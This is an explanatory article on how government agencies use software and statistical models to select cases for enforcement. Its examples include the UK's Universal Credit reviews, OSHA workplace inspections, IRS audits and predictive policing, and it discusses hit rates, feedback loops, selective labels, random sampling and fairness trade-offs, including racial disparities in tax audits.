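# Algorithmic targeting and prioritisation in government enforcement

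## What prioritisation tools do in enforcement, and what they leave to officials

Algorithmic targeting in enforcement is the use of software to choose which people, firms or places a public authority checks first. Tax offices use it to pick returns for audit, and benefit agencies use it to pick claims for review. Immigration services, police forces and inspectorates use it to order their caseloads. Once the software has selected or ranked a case, an official usually still makes the formal decision, such as whether a tax return is wrong or a payment should stop.

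The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, is testing a machine-learning model, according to IBTimes' *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026). The model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones to help pick which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, should go through a Targeted Case Review. *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) explains that DWP set up these reviews in 2022 to find and correct wrong payments across Universal Credit. A spokesperson promised that DWP staff would always make the decisions on the selected cases.

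There is no particular reason to doubt that promise, but it covers only what happens to a claim after someone opens it. Choosing which claims to open is a separate step. DWP had automated that step some time before the trial, using simple rules and random draws, and the model is a new way of doing it.

### From the whole caseload to a penalty

Many people and firms have to follow the rules an agency enforces, but the agency penalises only a small number of them. It first selects some for scrutiny, meaning any check it imposes on them, whether a review, audit, inspection, investigation or visit. Scrutiny leads to a finding, and a bad finding may lead to a sanction. The agency can use software at any of these stages.

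Algorithmic targeting can screen a whole population before anyone has singled out a claim. In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice requiring banks to check accounts that receive benefits against certain eligibility rules. The checks cover people nobody suspects, and banks must flag accounts where the claimant may have undeclared savings or have stayed abroad too long. "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", according to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*.

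A prioritisation tool selects cases from the population and puts them before an official in an ordered set called a worklist. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how DWP selected cases for Targeted Case Review by building rules to find activity, behaviour or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error, and adding some random cases to catch new kinds of error. A machine-learning model typically gives each case a prioritisation score, a number or category that sets its place in the order. The criteria for the score in the DWP trial are only partly public because the department wants to keep some of them confidential.

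A review agent first previews the claim, checking whether it is in scope and whether the claimant has complex needs, and deciding whether to arrange a home visit or a preliminary phone call. If the review goes ahead, the agent asks for evidence through the claimant's online journal. The claimant must send it within two weeks or risk having her payment suspended. The agent then reads the evidence and interviews her by telephone. In a process like this, software could also suggest which documents to request or which questions to ask.

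The next stage is the finding. The agent closes the review if the payment was right, or arranges to correct the overpayment or underpayment. The contractor TP had around 2,600 agents on this work by January 2025. They have no authority to decide on entitlement, so they pass cases that need such a decision to DWP staff. A tool at this stage might calculate a debt or recommend a particular finding.

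An agent who suspects fraud refers the claim to DWP's counter-fraud team, which can lead to a penalty or a prosecution. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of 22 October, the minister Lilian Greenwood told an MP that DWP does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Her answer is compatible with the trial because it rules out only direct referral. A model can still select a claim for review, and the agent who reviews it can refer it to the investigators. A claim that the model does not select will not reach them this way.

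### Between decision support and automated decision

A decision-support tool flags, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to an official. An automated decision takes effect without any real judgement by an official. DWP uses both. In a written answer of January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the minister Andrew Western said that the department automates decisions in some areas and tells customers when it has done so. He denied that it uses AI to automate decisions about access to its services.

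The mildest thing a tool can do is sort a queue. Every case stays in the queue and only the order changes, although staff who run out of time won't see the cases at the bottom. Being placed at the top can benefit the people concerned. DWP has a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in sooner. The department estimates that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the time of 49 full-time staff, according to the National Audit Office's press release *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (October 2026). Departments can use much the same technique to choose which families to help or which claimants to ask for evidence.

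A flag goes further than a sorted queue because it selects a case for scrutiny. The selection usually depends on a threshold, and nobody looks at the cases below it. A flag can also have an effect before any official sees it. Under the department's older model for benefit advances, for example, a flag holds up payment until a caseworker responds.

Further along, the software recommends an action, such as refusing a claim or inspecting a restaurant this week, and the official accepts the recommendation or overrides it. The term "override" also covers dropping a flagged case or taking cases out of the tool's ranked order. Close to the automated end, the software applies the action unless someone objects. For example, it might schedule a cut in payment for Friday and give an official until Thursday to cancel it. The official is formally in charge, but if she has four hundred of these cuts to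 review by Thursday, her judgement plays no real part in most of them. The law has its own tests for when such an arrangement counts as an automated decision.

DWP's review agents can exercise real judgement over the payment decision, but almost none over which claims they review. The National Audit Office found that agents completed an average of 1.07 reviews each per working day in 2024-25. An agent who spends most of a day on one claim and talks to the claimant is not rubber-stamping the decision. Nearly all of that attention, however, comes after selection. DWP allocates the cases, and the agent's preview settles whether a claim is in scope and how to handle the claimant. The preview checks do not include whether there was a good reason to select the claim.

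### Why agencies choose at all

DWP overpaid an estimated £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). This was 8.5% of its spending on the benefit, down from 9.7% the year before. Most of the overpayment was suspected fraud, and the rest came from mistakes by claimants and officials. The auditor has qualified the department's accounts over fraud and error for 38 years running.

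DWP cannot deal with this by checking everybody. Britain had 8.34 million people on Universal Credit in December 2025, according to Nation.Cymru's *DWP extends deadline for benefits switch in effort to help vulnerable claimants*. With about 6,000 agents, the department completed 924,000 reviews in 2024-25. At that pace, reviewing everyone once would take around nine years, or somewhat less because couples share a claim, and people's circumstances would have changed long before their turn came. The reviews also cost about £358 million over the programme's first three financial years, or roughly £310 each, against estimated savings of £581 million. An agency in this position has an obvious reason to try to find more errors with the same number of reviews.

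An agency could leave the choice to its staff, but officials who pick cases unaided also make mistakes. DWP's computer systems do not let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant at once, so a caseworker choosing by hand would often be guessing from part of the file. Tip-offs from the public depend on who has a neighbour or former partner with a grudge. An official who distrusts the self-employed, for example, will check more of them, find more errors as a result, and take those errors as proof that she was right. A model can go wrong in a similar way, since it learns from cases that somebody chose to check. An agency that checks anyone has to choose somehow, so the sensible comparison for any tool is with the selection that staff, fixed rules or a lottery would have made.

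### How often a check finds something

The usual measure of a selection method is its hit rate, the share of flagged cases in which scrutiny finds a violation or error. DWP uses the term for the share of reviewed claims that turn out to be incorrect, including those it drew at random. The National Audit Office put it at 20% for 2024-25, below the 24% that the department had expected. The rate has fallen every year as the programme has grown:

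| Financial year | Reviews completed | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 (from August) | 25,000 | 34% | 32% |
| 2023-24 | 202,000 | 25% | 24% |
| 2024-25 | 924,000 | 24% | 20% |

Some of that fall may come from growth alone, because an agency that starts with the claims it thinks most doubtful must move on to less doubtful ones when it reviews many times as many. The most recent figure is much the same. In November 2026, IBTimes reported that the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, put the share of reviews that identify a payment error at 21%.

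So about four in five reviews find nothing wrong, or roughly 740,000 reviews of correct claims in 2024-25. Many of these will have begun with a false flag, meaning a flag on a person or firm that turns out to have complied. The random cases did not, because no rule or model had marked them as risky.

A hit does not always mean that the claimant broke a rule, because the error may be DWP's own. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error even though it pays that other benefit itself and has the record. The National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018-19 and thinks these cases should count as official errors. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to take such income into account.

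A hit rate means little without a comparison. When DWP tested a random sample of claims for its annual fraud and error statistics in 2024-25, it found 24% of them incorrect, so random selection appears to have found errors at a higher rate than targeting did. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, an explainer by Stevens for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, notes that the early hit rate of 32% was also close to what random sampling was finding at the time.

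DWP replies that the two exercises measure different things. The random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger errors, so the sample will record more claims as incorrect. This is a reasonable point, and it means the 20% and 24% figures do not settle whether targeting works. DWP also claimed, in an equality analysis of October 2024, that targeting finds around 12 percentage points more error. The National Audit Office repeats this figure without the comparison behind it, so it is hard to know how far to rely on it. The cleanest test would compare targeted reviews with the randomly selected reviews in the same programme, using the same agents and the same threshold for an error. Ideally, it would count the money as well as the cases.

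### What a check costs someone who did nothing wrong

Even if staff always reach the right answer in the end, it matters whom the software selects, because scrutiny is itself a burden. A claimant whose payments were correct throughout still has to find the documents, meet the two-week deadline and sit through the interview, knowing that her income may stop if she makes a mistake. Welfare organisations told the National Audit Office that the reviews demand a great deal of information. They doubted that all of it was necessary and questioned whether vulnerable claimants could easily cope with the process. DWP points to its reminders and online guidance, and agents can pause a review when, for example, the claimant is in hospital.

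In the first empirical study of the scheme, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants after a review. They see significant questions about whether the process can stay fair as it spreads to millions of people, particularly since similar programmes in other countries have ended in systemic failures of administrative justice. Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common bad experiences are, but they provide evidence that the department's main measures, savings and hit rates, leave out. If a review upsets a claimant's life for a month and then confirms her payment, it appears in those figures only as a miss.

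A claimant under review also has little legal recourse. According to Stevens, she can appeal against a decision on entitlement after asking DWP to reconsider it, but she cannot appeal against a suspension and would have to seek judicial review, a court challenge to the lawfulness of the department's actions. If her payment is unchanged after DWP's review, she has no adverse entitlement decision to appeal against.

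Being left off the worklist can also harm claimants, because reviews uncover underpayments as well as overpayments. The National Audit Office reports that official error left benefit claimants an estimated £1.2 billion short in 2025-26. A model built to find only overpayments would tend to miss the people the department owes money.

Prioritisation also affects who ends up with the debts. If two claimants forget to report the same change in their rent and the tool selects only one of them, that claimant has to repay the money, while the other keeps it and may never learn of the overpayment. The official handling the selected case has applied the rules correctly and would win any appeal. But if the worklist leans towards one kind of claimant across several hundred thousand reviews, that group will have a larger share of the debts and fraud referrals than of the errors, even though every individual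 decision was right.

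## How records become a ranked list of cases

To build a worklist, an agency usually joins its records about each person or firm, decides what to predict, writes rules or fits a model, ranks the cases, and then cuts the list to the number its staff can check. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones, and an official who sees only the finished list will have trouble spotting it.

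### Joining the records

A government's records on one person are usually spread across several databases, which different offices keep for different purposes. If the databases all use the same identity number, they are easy to join. Otherwise, software has to compare names, addresses and dates of birth, and accept near matches.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called ELITE, made by the software company Palantir, to find people it may deport. Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, describe a user guide that the news site 404 Media obtained. According to the guide, ELITE draws on records from the health department, the citizenship agency and what is probably a commercial data broker, and gives each address a confidence score. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland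 Security's 2025 inventory of its AI systems, describes a narrower tool that extracts addresses from hard-to-read documents such as rap sheets and warrants. Feng and Stanley, who oppose the deportation campaign, think the inventory understates what the tool does. On either account, officers depend on the software to match people to the right addresses.

Ordinary business records are also hard to match accurately. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, could best choose which workplaces to inspect. They looked up workplaces from OSHA's inspection lists in a separate business database and found 21,517 of the entries they needed. In 1,060 of these, about 5%, the workplace had reported injuries for a year when the database listed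 it as not operating. Either one of the records was wrong or the match had linked two different workplaces.

The researchers dropped those entries, which is harder for an agency that has to rank everybody. They also replaced missing values with the sample average. OSHA, by contrast, can put a workplace on its inspection list solely for failing to send in its injury figures.

### Choosing what to predict

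An agency wants to know who is breaking the rules now, but its records contain only past outcomes, such as last year's injuries, old penalties or the tax that audits recovered. It has to pick one of these as a stand-in for current violations.

OSHA has long relied on injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) objected that this leads inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and away from firms that under-report injuries or expose workers to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The objection is strongest if the purpose of inspections is to catch violations, since visiting a compliant firm where people keep getting hurt may still help prevent injuries.

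Tax offices have to choose between easy cases and valuable ones. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) argues that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, puts a lot of weight on how easily it can prove an error, and so audits many low earners who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. Suppose it instead audited ten people with incomes above $10 million, found nothing in nine cases and collected $500,000 in the tenth. Its hit rate would be only 10%, but the average audit would bring in $50,000. The IRS would probably skip these people if it used a model trained to predict whether an audit finds any error, but it would start with them if the model were trained to predict the amount collected.

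### Rules, matches, scores and language models

The simplest tool is a set of hand-written rules. Claims Journal (2025) reported that in May 2025 OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme could select a workplace for a high injury rate in 2023, or for a rate that had been rising since 2021 and was at least twice the private-sector average. It could also select a workplace whose rate was far below its industry's average. This partly answers the objection from 2013, because a suspiciously good record may be false. Anyone with the data can work out why a rule selected a particular workplace, which helps when a firm complains. But the people who write the rules have to think of every pattern in advance.

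Data matching compares two sets of records and flags disagreements. A benefit office might compare the savings a claimant declared with what her bank holds, which is roughly the purpose of DWP's new bank checks. A mismatch gives the official a specific discrepancy to investigate instead of a general estimate of risk. But there may be an innocent explanation, such as money that belongs to a relative, or the software may have matched the wrong person.

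Agencies build statistical scores from past cases. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the IRS's version, the Discriminant Function system. It uses linear discriminant analysis to find the weighted sum of tax return entries that best separates returns that needed a significant correction from those that didn't. The IRS then applies the weights to new returns, and those with high scores are more likely to be audited.

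The newest type of tool reads free text. Since 2 May 2025, ICE has used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to sort tips from the public. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, another entry in DHS's 2025 inventory, the software writes a short English summary of each online tip and recommends a category from a fixed list. Staff can then get to the tips in urgent categories sooner. The category works as a crude prioritisation score, although it does not estimate how likely the tip is to be true.

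The software, which also comes from Palantir, uses commercial models without extra training on agency data, according to FedScoop. The IRS fitted the weights in its score to audits with known results, whereas ICE's models have not been trained on the results of past tips. They could plausibly put a vivid invented story in a more urgent category than a true but badly written one. Feng and Stanley found little public reporting on the product, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

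DHS rates the tip tool as not high-impact. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Ranking tips may well not meet that test, though the order still matters if staff cannot review every tip.

### Three ways to rank

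Once it has a score, the agency still has to decide what should come first. Write *p* for the chance that a case involves a violation, and *h* for the harm a violation would do, in money, injuries or whatever the agency cares about. It could rank cases by any of these:

- **Chance of a violation:** *p*
- **Chance times harm:** *p* × *h*
- **Harm that a check would prevent:** *H*₀ − *H*₁, where *H*₀ is the expected harm if nobody checks and *H*₁ is the expected harm if somebody does

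The rules can give quite different answers. Here are three invented firms:

| Firm | *p* | *h* | *p* × *h* | Share of harm a check would prevent | *H*₀ − *H*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 60% | £1,000 | £600 | 50% | £300 |
| Builder | 20% | £10,000 | £2,000 | 10% | £200 |
| Laundry | 30% | £4,000 | £1,200 | 75% | £900 |

An inspector with time for one visit would choose the bakery if she ranked the businesses by the chance of a violation, and the builder if she multiplied that chance by the harm a violation would cause. But the builder might pay its fine and carry on as before. In that case, she would choose the laundry if she ranked them by the harm a visit would prevent.

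Preventable harm is probably what most agencies ought to care about, but it is the hardest of these to estimate. An agency can either inspect the laundry or not, so it never sees both outcomes. It has to compare inspected firms with similar uninspected ones, and the most reliable way to get such groups is to choose which firms to inspect at random.

### Where the list stops

Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases, of which 500 involve violations, and enough staff to check 500. If it picks cases at random, it will find about 25 violations, because 5% of all cases involve one. If it checks the top 500 cases on a ranked list, and 20% of those involve violations, it will find 100. It will also check 400 people who complied and miss 400 of the 500 violations.

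Random selection does worse on both counts. It checks about 475 people who complied and misses about 475 violations. So a tool can be four times as good as chance even when four out of five of its flags are false.

The agency stops at case 500 only because it lacks the staff to go further, and case 501 may be almost as risky. If it doubled its staff and the next 500 cases had a hit rate of 12%, it would find 60 more violations, but its overall hit rate would fall from 20% to 16%. DWP's hit rate may also have fallen partly because it reviewed more claims.

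Cut-offs are less clear-cut in practice. OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with the help of state agencies, visits fewer than 1% of them. Johnson and colleagues describe how it rationed visits in the 2000s. Each year OSHA put the roughly 3,500 surveyed workplaces with the worst injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. An area office that could not inspect its whole primary list entered the number it could inspect into software, which picked that many at random. An office with time to spare moved on to the secondary list. Whether a workplace was inspected could therefore depend on its region as well as its injury record.

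The lists were also out of date. They used injuries from two years earlier, and inspectors had reached only 18% of their assigned workplaces by the end of the year in question and 73% a year later. A typical inspection therefore came about three years after the injuries that prompted it.

### What better ranking could do for workplace safety

Because OSHA's software drew workplaces at random, Johnson and colleagues could compare the workplaces it picked with similar ones it left out. Their sample had 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists. They estimate that, over five years, each inspection prevented 2.4 injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work, a 9% reduction. They value the benefit of an inspection at roughly $125,000, about 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

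They then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have averted with the same number of inspections if it had ranked workplaces differently. Choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have averted 1.9 times as many as the actual programme, according to the passage that Conversable Economist quotes. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and choosing those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries would have averted 2.2 times as many. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the researchers estimated that up to 16,000 fewer workers could have been injured over the decade.

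The last two rankings needed machine learning. One model predicted the injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another estimated how much an inspection would reduce them. Johnson and colleagues trained the models on a random half of their sample, tested the rankings on the other half, and repeated this 250 times with different splits.

The 1.9 is the most interesting of these figures because a four-year average can be calculated in a spreadsheet, yet it delivers about three quarters of the best model's improvement. Injury rates vary from year to year, so a workplace can top a one-year list after a single freak accident and have little left to fix. Size may also matter. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the models predicted the number of injuries, which tends to be higher at large sites, where one visit protects more people. An agency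 that has to explain its choices to firms could reasonably settle for the average.

It is uncertain how many injuries an inspection prevents. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the charity that funded the research, gives a reduction of only 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, and calls the evidence suggestive because it narrowly missed statistical significance. Much of the difference from higher estimates seems to arise because inspectors later visited 24% of the control group, which the 4% figure does not adjust for. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, also found fewer injuries in the year after an inspection cycle but no effect in later years. If they are right, assuming a five-year benefit seems too optimistic. The comparison between ranking rules might still hold, but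 doubling a smaller effect would prevent fewer injuries.

OSHA also never tried the alternative rankings. The researchers could test their injury predictions against later injuries, and the two matched well. They could not test the predicted effect of an inspection this way, since no workplace is both inspected and left alone. The 2.2 figure is therefore less well supported than the 2.1, and the difference is too small to justify much confidence in the more complicated rule.

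Firms might also behave differently under a new rule. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above and just below OSHA's cut-offs. Being just above raised the chance of an inspection by about 31 percentage points, but among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries later. The threat of inspection alone seems to have had little effect, but OSHA did not tell firms they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so they had little reason to react. OSHA now also sends warning letters to some workplaces with high injury rates, and the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* examines whether letters and inspections have a deterrent effect.

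### The cases nobody checks

Most agencies have no random sample to learn from. They know the outcome only for the cases they chose to check, a problem researchers call selective labels. In the example of 10,000 cases, the agency has results for 500 and none for the other 9,500. If it estimates the violation rate from those results, it gets 20%, four times the true figure. If it treats the unchecked cases as compliant, it mislabels 400 violators and trains its next model on those errors.

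Selective labels can also hide a whole type of violation. A tax office that never audits landlords will have no landlord errors on file, and a model trained on its files will tend to give landlords low scores. The office's hit rate could still look excellent. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) notes that employers likewise learn how well someone performs only if they hire her, and courts learn whether a prisoner reoffends only after her release.

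### How past checks shape later ones

The problem can get worse when an agency keeps updating its tool with the results of the inspections it chose to make. Suppose two districts each have a true violation rate of 10%, but the records contain 60 past violations from the first and 40 from the second, perhaps because the inspectors' office used to be in the first. The agency sends all of its 100 weekly inspections to the district with more recorded violations. Each week it finds about 10 violations there and none in the other district, where it isn't looking. After ten weeks the records show about 160 violations in the first district and 40 in the second, a fourfold difference between districts with the same true rate.

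Splitting the inspections in proportion to past finds would stop the gap from widening in relative terms, but it would not close it. With 60 inspections a week in the first district and 40 in the second, the agency finds about 6 and 4 violations. After ten weeks the recorded totals are 120 and 80, the same ratio as at the start. The agency could spot its error by dividing the new finds by the inspections, since 60 out of 600 and 40 out of 400 are both 10%. An agency can avoid much of this problem by counting its checks as well as its finds, provided it makes some checks everywhere.

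Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur and suggests where to patrol. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated police in Oakland, California, using a program called PredPol to look for drug crime. PredPol's model is adapted from one for earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. Lum and Isaac gave the program police records and used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. As the simulated patrols added the crimes they found to the records, the predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use and sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

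The simulation covered one city and one kind of crime, and its results depend on how well the surveys captured drug use. Some critics objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. That answers the specific objection, but many reports of drug crime presumably begin with an officer who was already there.

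Ensign and colleagues proved mathematically why such a loop can run away. Imagine an urn that holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go and puts it back. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. With *n*A and *n*B for the numbers of balls and *λ*A and *λ*B for the true crime rates, the chance that the next discovery comes from A is:

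*n*A*λ*A / (*n*A*λ*A + *n*B*λ*B)

To learn the true rates, the officer would need A's share of the balls to be *λ*A / (*λ*A + *λ*B). The ball counts distort this share because she goes more often to places where she has already found crime.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the starting numbers, and the officer never learns that the rates are the same. If the rates are 10% and 11%, she eventually goes only to the second district, although a split in proportion to crime would be about 48 to 52. In a version using Oakland's figures, a split based on the true rates would have sent 57% of patrols to the busier of two districts, but the simulation ended up sending 100% there. Including crimes that residents reported themselves reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

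Their remedy is to discard some of the discoveries from heavily patrolled places. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the agency ignores 90% of what they discover there. For the two districts with 60 and 40 inspections, it would keep about 2.4 of the 6 weekly finds from the first and 2.4 of the 4 from the second. Both then add equally to the records, and the old gap gradually matters less. The remedy fails if all the inspections go to one district, because the agency would discard every find.

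The model is deliberately simple, with one officer, two districts and no information except counts. It assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in line with the true rates. Ensign and colleagues accept that their remedy might not work if this assumption is wrong. The proof therefore shows that feedback can run away even under generous assumptions, but an agency would need its own data to measure how strong the effect is in its work.

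### Keeping some checks random

An agency can avoid much of this by choosing some of its cases at random. Through its National Research Program, the IRS randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year from groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, and to train the Discriminant Function score. Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS excludes the results of its targeted audits from that training, so the score is not trained on its own earlier selections.

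Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover tax and measure the tax gap. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, because they knew the result of every one. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, received the results a year late, and estimated the average error across the whole population.

| How the program chose | Tax recovered | Bias in the population estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
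|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted correction first | $43.6m | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 37.6% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, uses a model to predict the correction for each return. The program sorts the returns into bins by predicted risk, picks a bin, with better odds for the riskier ones, and draws a return from it at random. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, *q*, and the program divides each result by *q* when it estimates the average. A return that had a 1 in 100 chance counts a hundred times, because it also represents 99 similar returns that nobody audited.

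That weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate vary more, because one unusual result can count a hundred times. Across repeated runs, the estimate varied by 31% of the true value, compared with about 15% under random selection. A different setting reduced the 31% to 24.5% but gave up another $1 million of tax. The methods that recovered more tax also tended to pick people with higher incomes. The researchers treated the original audits as correct, but they acknowledge that auditors may miss some of what the richest taxpayers hide.

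In this comparison, random selection brought in less than a third of the tax that the program recovered by taking the highest predictions first, and more than half of the random audits found practically nothing. An honest taxpayer selected at random also faces a more extensive audit than most people the IRS suspects, because a research audit covers nearly the whole return, while an ordinary one covers only particular issues.

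An agency misses far fewer violations if it selects only a small share of its checks at random. If the agency with 10,000 cases selects 50 of its 500 checks this way, and the other 450 keep their 20% hit rate, it will find 92 or 93 violations instead of 100 and check seven or eight more people who complied. But it won't learn much from 50 random checks in one round. If the true violation rate is 5%, it could easily find one violation or four, and so estimate the rate at 2% or 8%. To get a usable estimate, it would have to pool the results of several rounds, which works only if people's behaviour hasn't changed much in the meantime.

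## Why some groups are checked more than others

If an agency picks cases at random, everyone has the same chance of being checked. Targeting is meant to make those chances unequal. It starts to look unfair when the people who are checked more often share a race, a nationality or an age, and most of them turn out to have complied.

A group can be checked more than others even when the agency's tool does not use the characteristic that defines the group. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, yet researchers have found a large racial gap in its audits. DWP has said that its model for benefit advances does not use nationality, but by its own figures the model refers foreign nationals more than twice as often as British ones.

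### Where unequal selection comes from

An agency may check some groups more than others because of the outcome it chose to predict, proxies in its data, or real differences in the error rates it records. These causes often occur together but have different remedies.

The choice of what a model predicts matters because groups may differ in the kinds of error they make. Suppose young claimants often make small mistakes and older claimants occasionally make large ones. A model that predicts whether a claimant has made any mistake will select mostly young people, while one that predicts the amount overpaid may select mostly older people. Both models could be accurate, and by choosing between them the agency chooses which group is checked more.

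A proxy is a data field that stands in for another characteristic, such as postcode for ethnicity. A benefit office may hold no data on nationality but know how far back each claimant's address history goes. False identities tend to have short histories, and so do real people who arrived in the country last year. A model that treats a short history as suspicious will flag both. The office could delete the field, but a recent first job or a new bank account reveals much the same information, and without any of these fields the office might catch fewer false identities.

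A group may also have a higher recorded error rate because its members do make more errors. Sometimes the rules are harder for them to follow. A parent who shares the care of a child with a former partner has more ways to get a family benefit wrong than a couple whose children always live at home. But feedback loops can exaggerate the difference, and officials may be quicker to call something an error when they distrust the person who made it.

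To investigate these causes, an agency can train a second model on the same data to predict a different outcome, remove suspected proxies to see whether the gap shrinks, or check a random sample from each group to estimate the true error rates.

### Equal hit rates and unequal burdens

Even with perfect data, an agency would have to decide what equal treatment means. If an agency flags 50 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B, and 20% of those flagged in each group have committed a violation, it finds 10 violations in A and 20 in B. It also checks 40 compliant people in A and 80 in B.

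The agency's flags are equally reliable for both groups, but compliant members of group B can rightly object that they are checked about twice as often as compliant members of group A.

To compare the groups fully, one has to know how many violators each contains. Suppose there are 50 in A and 100 in B:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 5% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 20% | 20% |
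| Share of violators caught | 20% | 20% |
| Share of compliant people checked | 4.2% | 8.9% |

The tool treats the groups equally on two of these measures and unequally on the other two. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why. Write *p* for the share of a group that breaks the rules, *v* for the hit rate, *c* for the share of violators caught and *f* for the share of compliant people checked. Then:

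*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*

If *v* and *c* are the same for two groups but *p* is not, *f* must differ too, unless the tool makes no false flags or catches nobody. Better software can flag fewer compliant people, but it cannot make *v*, *c* and *f* all equal across the two groups while it still makes false flags.

The agency could flag 75 people in each group instead. It would then go further down the list in A and stop sooner in B, so its hit rate would probably fall in A and rise in B. Compliant people would face more similar odds of a check, but the agency would skip some people in B who looked riskier than people it checked in A. Whether that is worth doing depends mainly on how much a check harms someone who has done nothing wrong. Equal hit rates may be enough if the check is a two-minute question, but the share of compliant people checked deserves much more weight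 if a check stops someone's income.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

To study tax audits by race, Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues (2023) had to estimate each taxpayer's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, they used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each person was Black. A surname common among Black Americans raises the probability, and an address in a mostly white neighbourhood lowers it. They applied the method to about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and around 780,000 audits.

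They then estimated the gap in two ways. Their weighted average counts someone with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. If *b* is a taxpayer's probability and *Y* is 1 for an audit and 0 otherwise, the audit rate for Black taxpayers is:

Σ*bY* / Σ*b*

This tends to understate the gap, because each group's average includes part of the other group. The alternative is to fit a straight line to audit rates against *b* and compare its values at *b* = 0% and *b* = 100%. That overstates the gap if the IRS audits people in mostly Black neighbourhoods more often regardless of their own race. The researchers used voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race when they register, to test whether the true gap lies between the two estimates, and it appeared to. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times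 the rate of everyone else.

Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, but this explains only part of the gap, because the IRS also audited Black claimants at nearly three times the rate of other claimants. Black claimants made about 21% of the claims and received about 43% of the audits.

The researchers used the IRS's random audits to test whether more errors by Black claimants could explain their higher audit rate. They found that if the IRS had tried to recover as much unpaid tax as possible, it would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate. But a model they trained to predict whether a return contained an error selected Black claimants more often.

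One tax return might have a 60% chance of a $500 error, and another a 20% chance of a $10,000 error. The expected error is $300 on the first return and $2,000 on the second. An office that wants as few fruitless audits as possible will choose the first return, while an office that wants to recover the most money will choose the second. If Black claimants file more returns with likely but small errors, the office that avoids fruitless audits will audit them more, even if it doesn't use race to select returns.

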